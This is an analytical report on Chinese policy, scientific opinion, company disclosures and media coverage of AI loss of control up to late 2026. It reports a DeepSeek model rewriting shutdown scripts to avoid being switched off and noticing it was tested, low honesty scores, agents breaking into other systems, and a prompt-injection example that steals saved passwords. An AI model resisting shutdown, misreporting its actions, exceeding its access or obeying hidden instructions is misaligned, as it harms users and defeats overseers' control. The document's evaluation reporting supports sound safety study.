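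## How far has loss of control entered Chinese government policy?

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned a conference in Shanghai that people could lose control of AI. Chinese expert bodies had used similar language since 2021, and the government's voluntary guidelines now include a principle on preventing loss of control. But the binding rules for AI companies mostly cover the text and images their products generate. How worried the government appears depends on whether one reads its speeches, guidelines or laws, and on how a few Chinese words are translated.

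### What the Chinese words mean

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An English speaker who reads about "AI safety" will probably think of accidents or runaway systems, while "AI security" suggests hackers and spies. A Chinese official who writes about AI *anquan* could mean any of these, or "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open.

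*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and official translations don't settle which is meant. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the government's latest guidelines on AI risk, the word is translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. "AI Security Governance Framework" would have been just as accurate, but would have suggested a technical document about network security.

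Chinese officials have demanded for years that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" (*kekong*, 可控). Sheehan thinks this slogan was originally about national security and China's own command of the technology. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati notes that "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. If a Chinese power company replaced an American model with a Chinese one, officials could call its AI more controllable even if the new model ignored instructions more often.

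*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", can also describe a car skidding and is harder to misread, but Chinese writers on AI use it to mean different things. Arcesati points to an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, that leaned towards a broad idea of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power. That concern is closer to passive loss of control than to systems that undermine their operators.

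Translation can also suggest more agreement with Western concerns than there is. In his July speech Xi distinguished *neisheng* (内生) from *yansheng* (衍生) risks, which the DigiChina contributors translate as "inherent and secondary". In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Kristy Loke translates them as "internal" and "external" to AI systems and sees an overlap with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse. But TC260's guidelines use *yansheng* for wider social effects. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng gave employment and ethics as examples in a television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). If Xi was borrowing the guidelines' vocabulary, his *yansheng* risks were social effects, such as those on employment, rather than misuse.

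### The documents, 2021 to 2026

Only one of the main documents is a law, and it gives AI developers no new duties.

| Date | Document | Issued by | Legal force | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | Expert committee of the science ministry | Soft law | AI should always be under human control |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Communist Party leadership | Party policy | Calls for oversight of AI *anquan* without naming the risk |
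| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Voluntary | Lists it among the risks |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign ministry | Diplomatic proposal | Seeks "a widely recognized safety governance framework" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | Voluntary | Makes preventing it a principle |
| September 2025 | Emergency-response standard | TC260 | Practice guidelines | Not mentioned |
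| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | Binding | Not mentioned |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Voluntary | Warns that AI that improves itself may outrun human control |

The 2021 norms came from a single ministry's advisers, so they did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi put nearly the same sentence into his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. China signed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks later. Sheehan treats both as significant but not as proof that top leaders were concerned, partly because Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making.

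The Third Plenum is a party meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. Its 2024 decision devoted one clause to AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on public security that first covers food and drug safety, biosafety and, just before AI, cybersecurity. AI-generated content has a separate section. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to epidemics or industrial disasters.

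That inference is careful, but the official explanations that followed emphasised different risks. An explainer published with the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily* came much closer to Western ideas of AI safety and called for research to keep large general-purpose models controllable. The CAC would write many of the rules. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, gave leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations as examples of misuse to prevent, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

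TC260 published its first framework that September to implement Xi's 2023 initiative, according to the introduction reprinted in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The second version, published a year later, went much further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version's proposals for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would let people stop an AI system in an extreme situation. That version also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. A researcher quoted in China Daily called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

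Guidelines of this kind can turn into rules fairly quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Within a year, some of those standards were in force, requiring labels on AI-generated content. The framework's warnings about loss of control had not led to a comparable requirement.

Loss of control does not always carry over from principles to procedures. The newsletter AI Safety in China finds no reference to it in TC260's emergency-response standard, which sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, grades them on four levels of severity, and tells companies when to suspend a service and notify regulators. If an AI agent copied itself out of a laboratory, the company would have to report it under one of these categories, presumably as a cyberattack. The newsletter notes that the same reporting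 channels could later handle more extreme cases.

The revised Cybersecurity Law is similarly general. Its new Article 20, which is in a chapter on what the government should promote, says the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. A separate AI law has been under discussion since 2023, but legislators have not treated it as urgent. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at a state academy, wants such a law to let the central government suspend AI development that poses an existential risk. His proposal implies that no statute clearly grants that power now. In practice, Chinese authorities can stop a company without a special law, as when they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale in 2020, two days before trading was due to begin.

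### What Xi said in 2026

Xi raised loss of control in January 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, but he was talking about future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it is already going wrong.

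Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, speaking there in person for the first time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and that people must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. Xiaomeng Lu, another DigiChina contributor, was struck by how prominent the passage was, because Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it in a list.

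Arcesati nevertheless doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. Xi might fear that AI will behave unpredictably without having any view on whether a system could learn the wrong goals. Emergency shutdown procedures would be useful in either case, but only someone worried about learned goals would have much reason to fund alignment research.

TC260's third framework came out in September and is more specific than Xi was. Its preface says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Andy Burnham gave British MPs much the same warning 11 weeks later. The framework also has a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, but it describes promoting innovation as the "first priority". Wen Yuheng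 said in his interview that companies are not obliged to follow the framework, but regulators can judge them against it during inspections.

### Has the worry reached the top?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks China has repeatedly shown it wants to coordinate with other countries on the dangers of AI. Its memo cites Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button". It also cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected threat.

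The quotations are real and unusually vivid for diplomats. But MIRI, which wants governments to act together against superhuman AI, collected only encouraging ones, and every government statement in the memo was made to an international audience. Readers can't tell from the memo alone whether officials say the same things to each other.

The evidence from inside China is better. The Politburo session and the speech to scientists were domestic occasions. Sheehan and Singer argue that the second framework was also written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it during China's national cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the third framework came out at the same event a year later.

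Some of the experts who worry most about catastrophic risk also have access to the leadership. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's loose equivalent of an AI safety institute. It concluded that a speech by Xi suggested the association's experts "may be influencing" the leaders' thinking. Xi's 2026 statements have made that more plausible.

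### What do the regulators enforce?

Officials' requirements for companies are the strongest evidence that they still mean something else by *anquan*. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, a company must file a model with the CAC before launching it in China, and the model must meet the regulator's standards. A standard in force since November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. It lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

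Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended WAIC in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he thinks the regulators are unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same publication, disagrees in part. He calls Xi's remarks "groundbreaking", and one AI safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo believes that the meaning of *anquan* is starting to widen.

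The two are partly describing different people. Graylin reported on regulators and companies, while Triolo spent much of his time with evaluation laboratories and policy institutes. Even Triolo sees little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of these, has the legal power to demand access to other developers' models before release. A Chinese company risks losing its licence to operate if it skips the political questions, but faces no comparable risk if it never tests whether its agent will evade monitoring.

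The party's desire for political control over AI and its desire to keep AI under human control may still have the same motive. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control and "therefore the party's" as well. A government that won't tolerate disobedient chatbots is unlikely to accept AI agents that disobey. But the two kinds of control require different tests, and asking a model all 2,000 questions would not show whether it would resist being switched off.

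Judging concern only by binding rules can also understate it. The United States had no federal law on loss of control in late 2026 either, although some people in Washington were worried. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC has deliberately avoided new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. The lack of a rule could therefore reflect a general preference for light regulation more than indifference to loss of control.

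### Where CAICT ranked the risk

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, set out how it would rank AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Although it judged that loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be very severe, it rated the risk "medium-low priority" because it seemed unlikely soon and depended on immature technology. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium.

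The third criterion can change which risk comes first. If a runaway system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10 trillion yuan of damage this year, and data leaks were certain to cause one billion, the expected damage from the runaway system would be 10 billion yuan, ten times that from the leaks. CAICT's approach could still put the leaks first, because existing technology already causes them. That is a sensible way to decide what inspectors should do next month, but it is less suitable for a danger that might develop faster than the government can write rules, which is what TC260's third framework warns about.

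The report containing the ranking had four authors, whose affiliations included the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. The report, which comes from a state-affiliated body, also acknowledges that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. China Media Project criticises the same difference.

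CAICT's safety tests have changed focus twice. Ding found that its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but that a May 2025 update reported only hallucinations, which are false statements that models make confidently. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT released a new version in February 2026 that includes deception, self-awareness and loss of control. The low ranking therefore describes official thinking in late 2025, before Xi's warnings and before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. CAICT may rank the risk higher now, although it could have added the test without making loss of control a priority.

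### A bid for international standing?

Xiaomeng Lu attributes the change in tone to China's progress in AI and its international ambitions. She argues that when Chinese models were well behind American ones, decision makers in Beijing considered the dangers of the most advanced models remote. Now that the gap has narrowed, China wants to lead internationally, and to be credible it has to address other countries' fears. The timing of Xi's speech supports her explanation, since he gave it a day after 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over how the world governs AI.

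But the timing fits sincere concern equally well. A government whose companies build weak models has little reason to fear that one will escape. As the models improve, both the danger and the diplomatic value of talking about it increase, so we can't infer from the date of the speech which of them motivated Xi. The domestic documents are evidence against the view that all of this is for show, but not against Lu's more moderate position, which leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

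Measures that required China to sacrifice something would be more informative. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish, which would slow the spread of the freely downloadable models that have won China customers abroad. The motive for such measures could still be unclear. Before Beijing introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, Arcesati pointed out that such restrictions might come from worry about alignment or from a wish to stop technology leaking to rivals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded in October that the controls did not mean the end of open models.

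The evidence so far suggests that China's leaders and their technical advisers regard loss of control as a real danger, but that the state gives it much lower priority than controlling political content and promoting economic growth when deciding what companies must do. A binding requirement to test advanced models for loss of control would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

### Talks with the United States

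Most of what is known about AI at the 2026 US–China summits comes from officials' remarks, because the two governments put little in writing. The clearest earlier commitment dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A year later, when he met President Donald Trump in South Korea, Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" on AI. The American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject.

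Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Speakers at CFR's *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* noted that both governments published written accounts of the first day, but journalists had to rely mainly on interviews for the second. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* counts AI among the important subjects that received only "a light touch". Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*. By that reasoning, the United States could become unwilling to talk if China caught up, which is when both countries would have the systems most worth discussing.

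The September summit in Washington had a more concrete result. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi again asked for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" and Trump resisted curbs, but they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House added that both leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The new name has no legal effect. The channel could help even if the two governments distrust each other. For example, if an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel would not oblige either country to test its models or slow their development.

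Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump rejected global rules for AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but this was Bessent's spoken account, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

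The word "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who approves every strike, or one who approved the software six months earlier. The promise would also have been easy for Xi to accept, since a Chinese government paper on arms control had called a year earlier for weapon systems to stay under human control. And because the promise is about who makes military decisions, it does little to stop a civilian system from escaping its developers' control.

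Before one of the summits, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. It is unclear from the public record of 2026 whether he was right. Xi repeatedly asked for coordination, while Trump rejected international rules. But as long as the Americans were going to refuse, Xi could ask for coordination without having to accept any limits on Chinese companies.

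## What do Chinese scientists, companies and media say about AI safety?

Chinese AI scientists wrote about machines escaping human control years before President Xi Jinping publicly mentioned the danger. China's AI companies promised in 2024 to test their models for serious risks, but published very little about the results until late 2026. The Chinese media mostly celebrate AI, though official warnings about one AI agent reached a large audience in the spring of 2026.

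### What the scientists have said

Several of the scientists who have discussed these risks are close to policymakers. Gao Wen lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning did so in April 2025. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and, according to AI Safety in China, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. The table gives one dated statement from each of seven others, made alone or jointly.

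| Scientist | Date | Statement | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning | 2017 | However intelligent machines become, they cannot completely replace people, so AI systems need human judgement | Specialists, in an English-language Chinese journal |
| Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun | 2021 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, could be unreliable and uncontrollable | Chinese engineers and policymakers |
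| Zhang Bo | 2022 | People have already lost control of AI while its intelligence is still rudimentary | An internet conference in Wuzhen, China |
| Zeng Yi | July 2023 | Nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans | The UN Security Council |
| Andrew Yao | March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval | Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing |
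| Zhang Ya-Qin | December 2025 | Deception by AI models is a growing problem, and AI agents could set off unpredictable chains of failures | A lecture, published in March 2026 |

Zhang Bo used "lost control" broadly, to mean that engineers struggle to control neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI. His examples of present dangers included fraud with fake videos. Yao's statement is much closer to what Western researchers mean by loss of control.

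The 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and five colleagues traces the danger of AGI to models that people can't interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and a machine "consciousness" that people can't control. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, these roughly match the categories that Western researchers use, but Gao and Huang's paper is muddled. In one place "consciousness" seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently, and in another a tendency to evade control. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then calls this extremely difficult.

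A muddled paper can still be good evidence of concern. In 2021, before ChatGPT, most people considered the technology remote, and a Chinese engineer had little to gain abroad by writing about it in Chinese. The paper's confusion suggests that few colleagues had argued with the authors about the details.

Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has discussed AI risk publicly for longer than most. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a "super brain" that would surpass humanity, but said it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred speeding up work on defences to restraining AI, and said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. The academy has not produced much safety research.

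Zhou argues for what he calls the AI-45° Law, under which safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. But nobody has a common unit for the two, so the angle depends on the scales chosen. A laboratory could raise its line from 30 degrees to 45 without making any model safer, by stretching the safety scale by 73 per cent.

The laboratory tests models against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", at which development or deployment should stop. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory published a plan for managing risks in July 2025, together with test results. Some of the models it tested had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one.

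### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo are unlikely to be talking about safety to reassure foreigners while China races ahead. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted in English. Zeng's speech to the Security Council and Yao's joint statement with foreign scientists are weaker evidence of sincere concern, because both were partly or wholly meant for people abroad.

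Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, but they have a good deal of freedom on questions that the leadership has not settled. Their statements from before Xi's speech of July 2026 are therefore more informative than later ones, because a professor who warns of loss of control now may be quoting him rather than expressing a long-held fear.

Chinese and Western scientists who worry about these risks increasingly work together. The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and the policy scholar Xue Lan alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. This shows agreement among people who chose to attend such meetings, but it is little evidence of what the average Chinese researcher thinks.

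In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 28 years among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who took it in the United States. The survey is old, and expecting powerful AI soon doesn't mean expecting it to be dangerous. But the forecasts don't support the idea that Chinese researchers worry less because they find powerful AI harder to imagine.

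Some prominent Chinese scientists have since kept roughly the same date, while many of their American colleagues now expect AGI much sooner than they did. Counting 28 years from 2016 gives 2044, and Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045. Zhang Ya-Qin said in his 2025 lecture that it would take another 15 to 20 years, though his definition is demanding because it includes physical and biological intelligence as well as the kind that works with information. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can be sincerely worried about it and still see no reason to slow down now.

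### The sceptics

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, is probably the best-known Chinese executive to argue that people fear AI too much. He told a Beijing forum in May 2023 that the greatest threat to humanity was to stop innovating, rather than the uncertainty that innovation brings. A year later, in Paris, he said that AGI was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, told Elon Musk in a public debate in Shanghai in 2019 that he did not consider AI a threat because people were much cleverer than computers.

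Both men built companies that profit from AI, so their optimism deserves the same suspicion as an American executive's warnings. Ma's claim that computers are less clever than people was a reason for calm in 2019, but it gets weaker with every new model. Li's argument about the downsides of stopping does not depend on how capable AI is.

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued in 2018 that existing techniques would not automatically lead to "strong AI", a machine with a mind like a person's, and that mainstream researchers were not trying to build one. But he thought that nobody should try, because such a machine could endanger human survival. Chinese and American companies have since made AGI their stated goal, which undermines his claim about what researchers are trying to build and makes his warning more relevant.

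Other Chinese critics doubt the benefits of AI more than its safety. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes complaints about overhyped technology, uncoordinated deployment and effects on labour, as well as general concerns about safety. A column in Taipei Times (2025) noted that such critics can easily be drowned out in China's tightly controlled media. These critics are in some ways bolder than the scientists who warn about loss of control, because calls to keep AI controllable fit an official slogan and complaints that the government's AI drive wastes money do not.

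### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance linked to the think tank CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by trying to make them misbehave, and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments also covered research on the risks of the most advanced systems.

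At WAIC in July 2025, companies renewed the commitments with slightly more emphasis on those risks. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, by then the most famous original signatory, was absent from the second round. Thirteen companies made another set of commitments in February 2026, this time on AI agents.

According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Zhipu, also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of an international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledge, though compliance was patchy everywhere.

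The best count of what Chinese companies disclose comes from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the results:

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published a test result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
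| Published that result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The headline figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts every release equally. A company that published test results for its flagship model but not for 27 smaller variants would score 3.6 per cent. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does. But the delays shown in the second row are hard to excuse. Of the 31 models with published results, 22 were already available when the results appeared, so outsiders could not have used those results to object to the launch.

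Part of the reason, Lee argues, is that the rules on political content are a more immediate constraint on these companies.

### A change in late 2026

Several companies became more open in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The card included independent evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. When Tencent announced the model on 4 November, it promised to release the card within days, along with the model weights, the files that let others run the model themselves (Tencent, 2026).

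Most of the other measures targeted misuse. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its new flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. These steps make it harder for criminals to use the models, but they do little to make the models themselves easier to control.

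Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates models and advises companies and governments, runs a platform that monitors leading developers in several countries. In May 2026 it reported the same imbalance, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

The platform measures honesty, among other things, because a model that misreports its own actions is harder to supervise. In its first results, from the third quarter of 2025, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on an honesty test and 30 per cent scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The weakness was evidently not limited to Chinese models.

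Chinese research on severe risks has also grown. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month, with much of the work coming from 11 research groups. The monthly count was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is almost a fourfold rise in two years, but AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so safety's share may have risen much less. Most of the groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers.

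### DeepSeek's shutdown test

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model for five dangers, including loss of control. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best models in all five areas.

In tests without extra safeguards, however, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With safeguards, the figure fell to 12 per cent. At that rate, there would still be about a 72 per cent chance of the model rewriting the script at least once in ten independent shutdown attempts.

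Researchers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the test conditions are unlikely to match ordinary use. The model also often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and Concordia AI warns readers to interpret the result with care. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the shutdown script as another puzzle. The 40 per cent figure shows that the model can interfere with a shutdown, but not how often it would do so in a company's computer system.

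DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the safeguards. The 40 per cent figure applies to those users. Attempts to bypass the safeguards also worked, lowering the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

Concordia AI says that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings, and the unflattering shutdown result makes this credible. The assessment's timing is a bigger weakness. If "0813" in the model's name refers to 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after that version of the model. That was too late to inform the decision to release it, though the assessment could still help people decide how to use it.

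Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which also works in the field. It runs a forum at WAIC, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, sits on the Singapore steering committee with Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Concordia has no obvious reason to invent concern, but because its business is AI safety, it will see more concern than a visitor to a typical Chinese start-up would.

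State-backed testing offers a partial check. Companies can register their models for safety tests by CAICT, which issues certificates and publicises results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). But CAICT has usually not named the models in its results. When it found early in 2026 that many agents running on phones and other devices struggled to refuse unsafe tasks, customers could not tell which ones to avoid.

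The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that leaders of Z.ai, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had spoken more explicitly about existential risk but had not produced safety plans to match. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie has since said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

### How the media treat AI risk

Before ChatGPT was released, Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer compared articles about AI in the online *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, with those on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. They found that both were largely optimistic and focused on the economy. Companies that sell AI also publish on WeChat, which may help explain why a commercial platform with millions of authors was not more critical than the Party's newspaper.

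Coverage of Seedance 2.0, a video generator that the Chinese company ByteDance launched in early 2026, followed a similar pattern. The Star reported that Hollywood film-makers said their jobs were becoming obsolete, while a hashtag about overseas praise for Seedance became a top trend on Chinese social media. The director Jia Zhangke used it to make a short film and wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing cinema. Some people were uneasy, including the founder of a leading video game company, who predicted "unprecedented challenges" for copyright law.

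State media have been hostile to foreign calls for a slowdown. When American AI leaders renewed those calls in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering" and state media called them a "Cold War playbook", Lee reports. Yet that spring, state media had widely shared an article by Chinese legal scholars saying that AI's extreme risks, including loss of control, could not be ignored. State media probably treated the two differently because the scholars wanted better standards and emergency procedures, not the slowdown in development that the Americans wanted.

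### The OpenClaw warnings

Thousands of people queued to have the AI agent OpenClaw installed, and it gave many Chinese users their first experience of software that acts on their behalf. Its symbol is a lobster, so users called using it "raising lobsters". Such an agent can read its owner's email, open files and send messages, which makes it useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful.

AI Safety in China traces how the official warnings built up. On 5 February a vulnerability database under the industry ministry reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency centre listed several dangers, including malicious plug-ins and agents that misunderstand what users want. It also warned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page. For example, a woman might ask her agent to summarise a page about flats for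 rent that contains invisible instructions to send her saved passwords to a stranger. The agent may follow them because it processes her request and the hidden text in much the same way.

A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The topic passed one million views on the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency centre's warning more than 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software safely.

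A million views is not many on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and some people no doubt clicked out of curiosity about why an intelligence service had written about lobsters. The 100,000 forwards are better evidence of interest, since people chose to pass the warning on. Neither figure shows whether anyone uninstalled the software. The warnings may have helped it spread, because a manual on safe use suggests that the software can be used safely.

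The warnings were mostly about cybersecurity. An agent that misunderstands its user is a small example of an alignment problem, but officials did not present it as a step towards AI that escapes human control. The episode shows that Chinese authorities will widely publicise a danger from AI when they can tell people what to do about it. It may also have made later warnings easier to understand, since someone whose agent has deleted the wrong folder can more easily imagine a larger failure.

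### What students thought in 2024

The best-known Chinese survey on AI and human extinction is Corvino and Li's, from April 2024. The two researchers, both affiliated with Peking University, questioned 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. When they asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI scored lowest, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

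People in the nine Western countries in YouGov's 2025 survey also chose nuclear war far more often than AI, so this ranking may not be evidence of Chinese complacency.

Among problems with AI, the students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk, which ranked ahead of inequality and bias. So existential risk from AI ranked low among threats to humanity but fairly high among problems with AI. Both answers make sense for a student who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone but would be very alarmed if it could.

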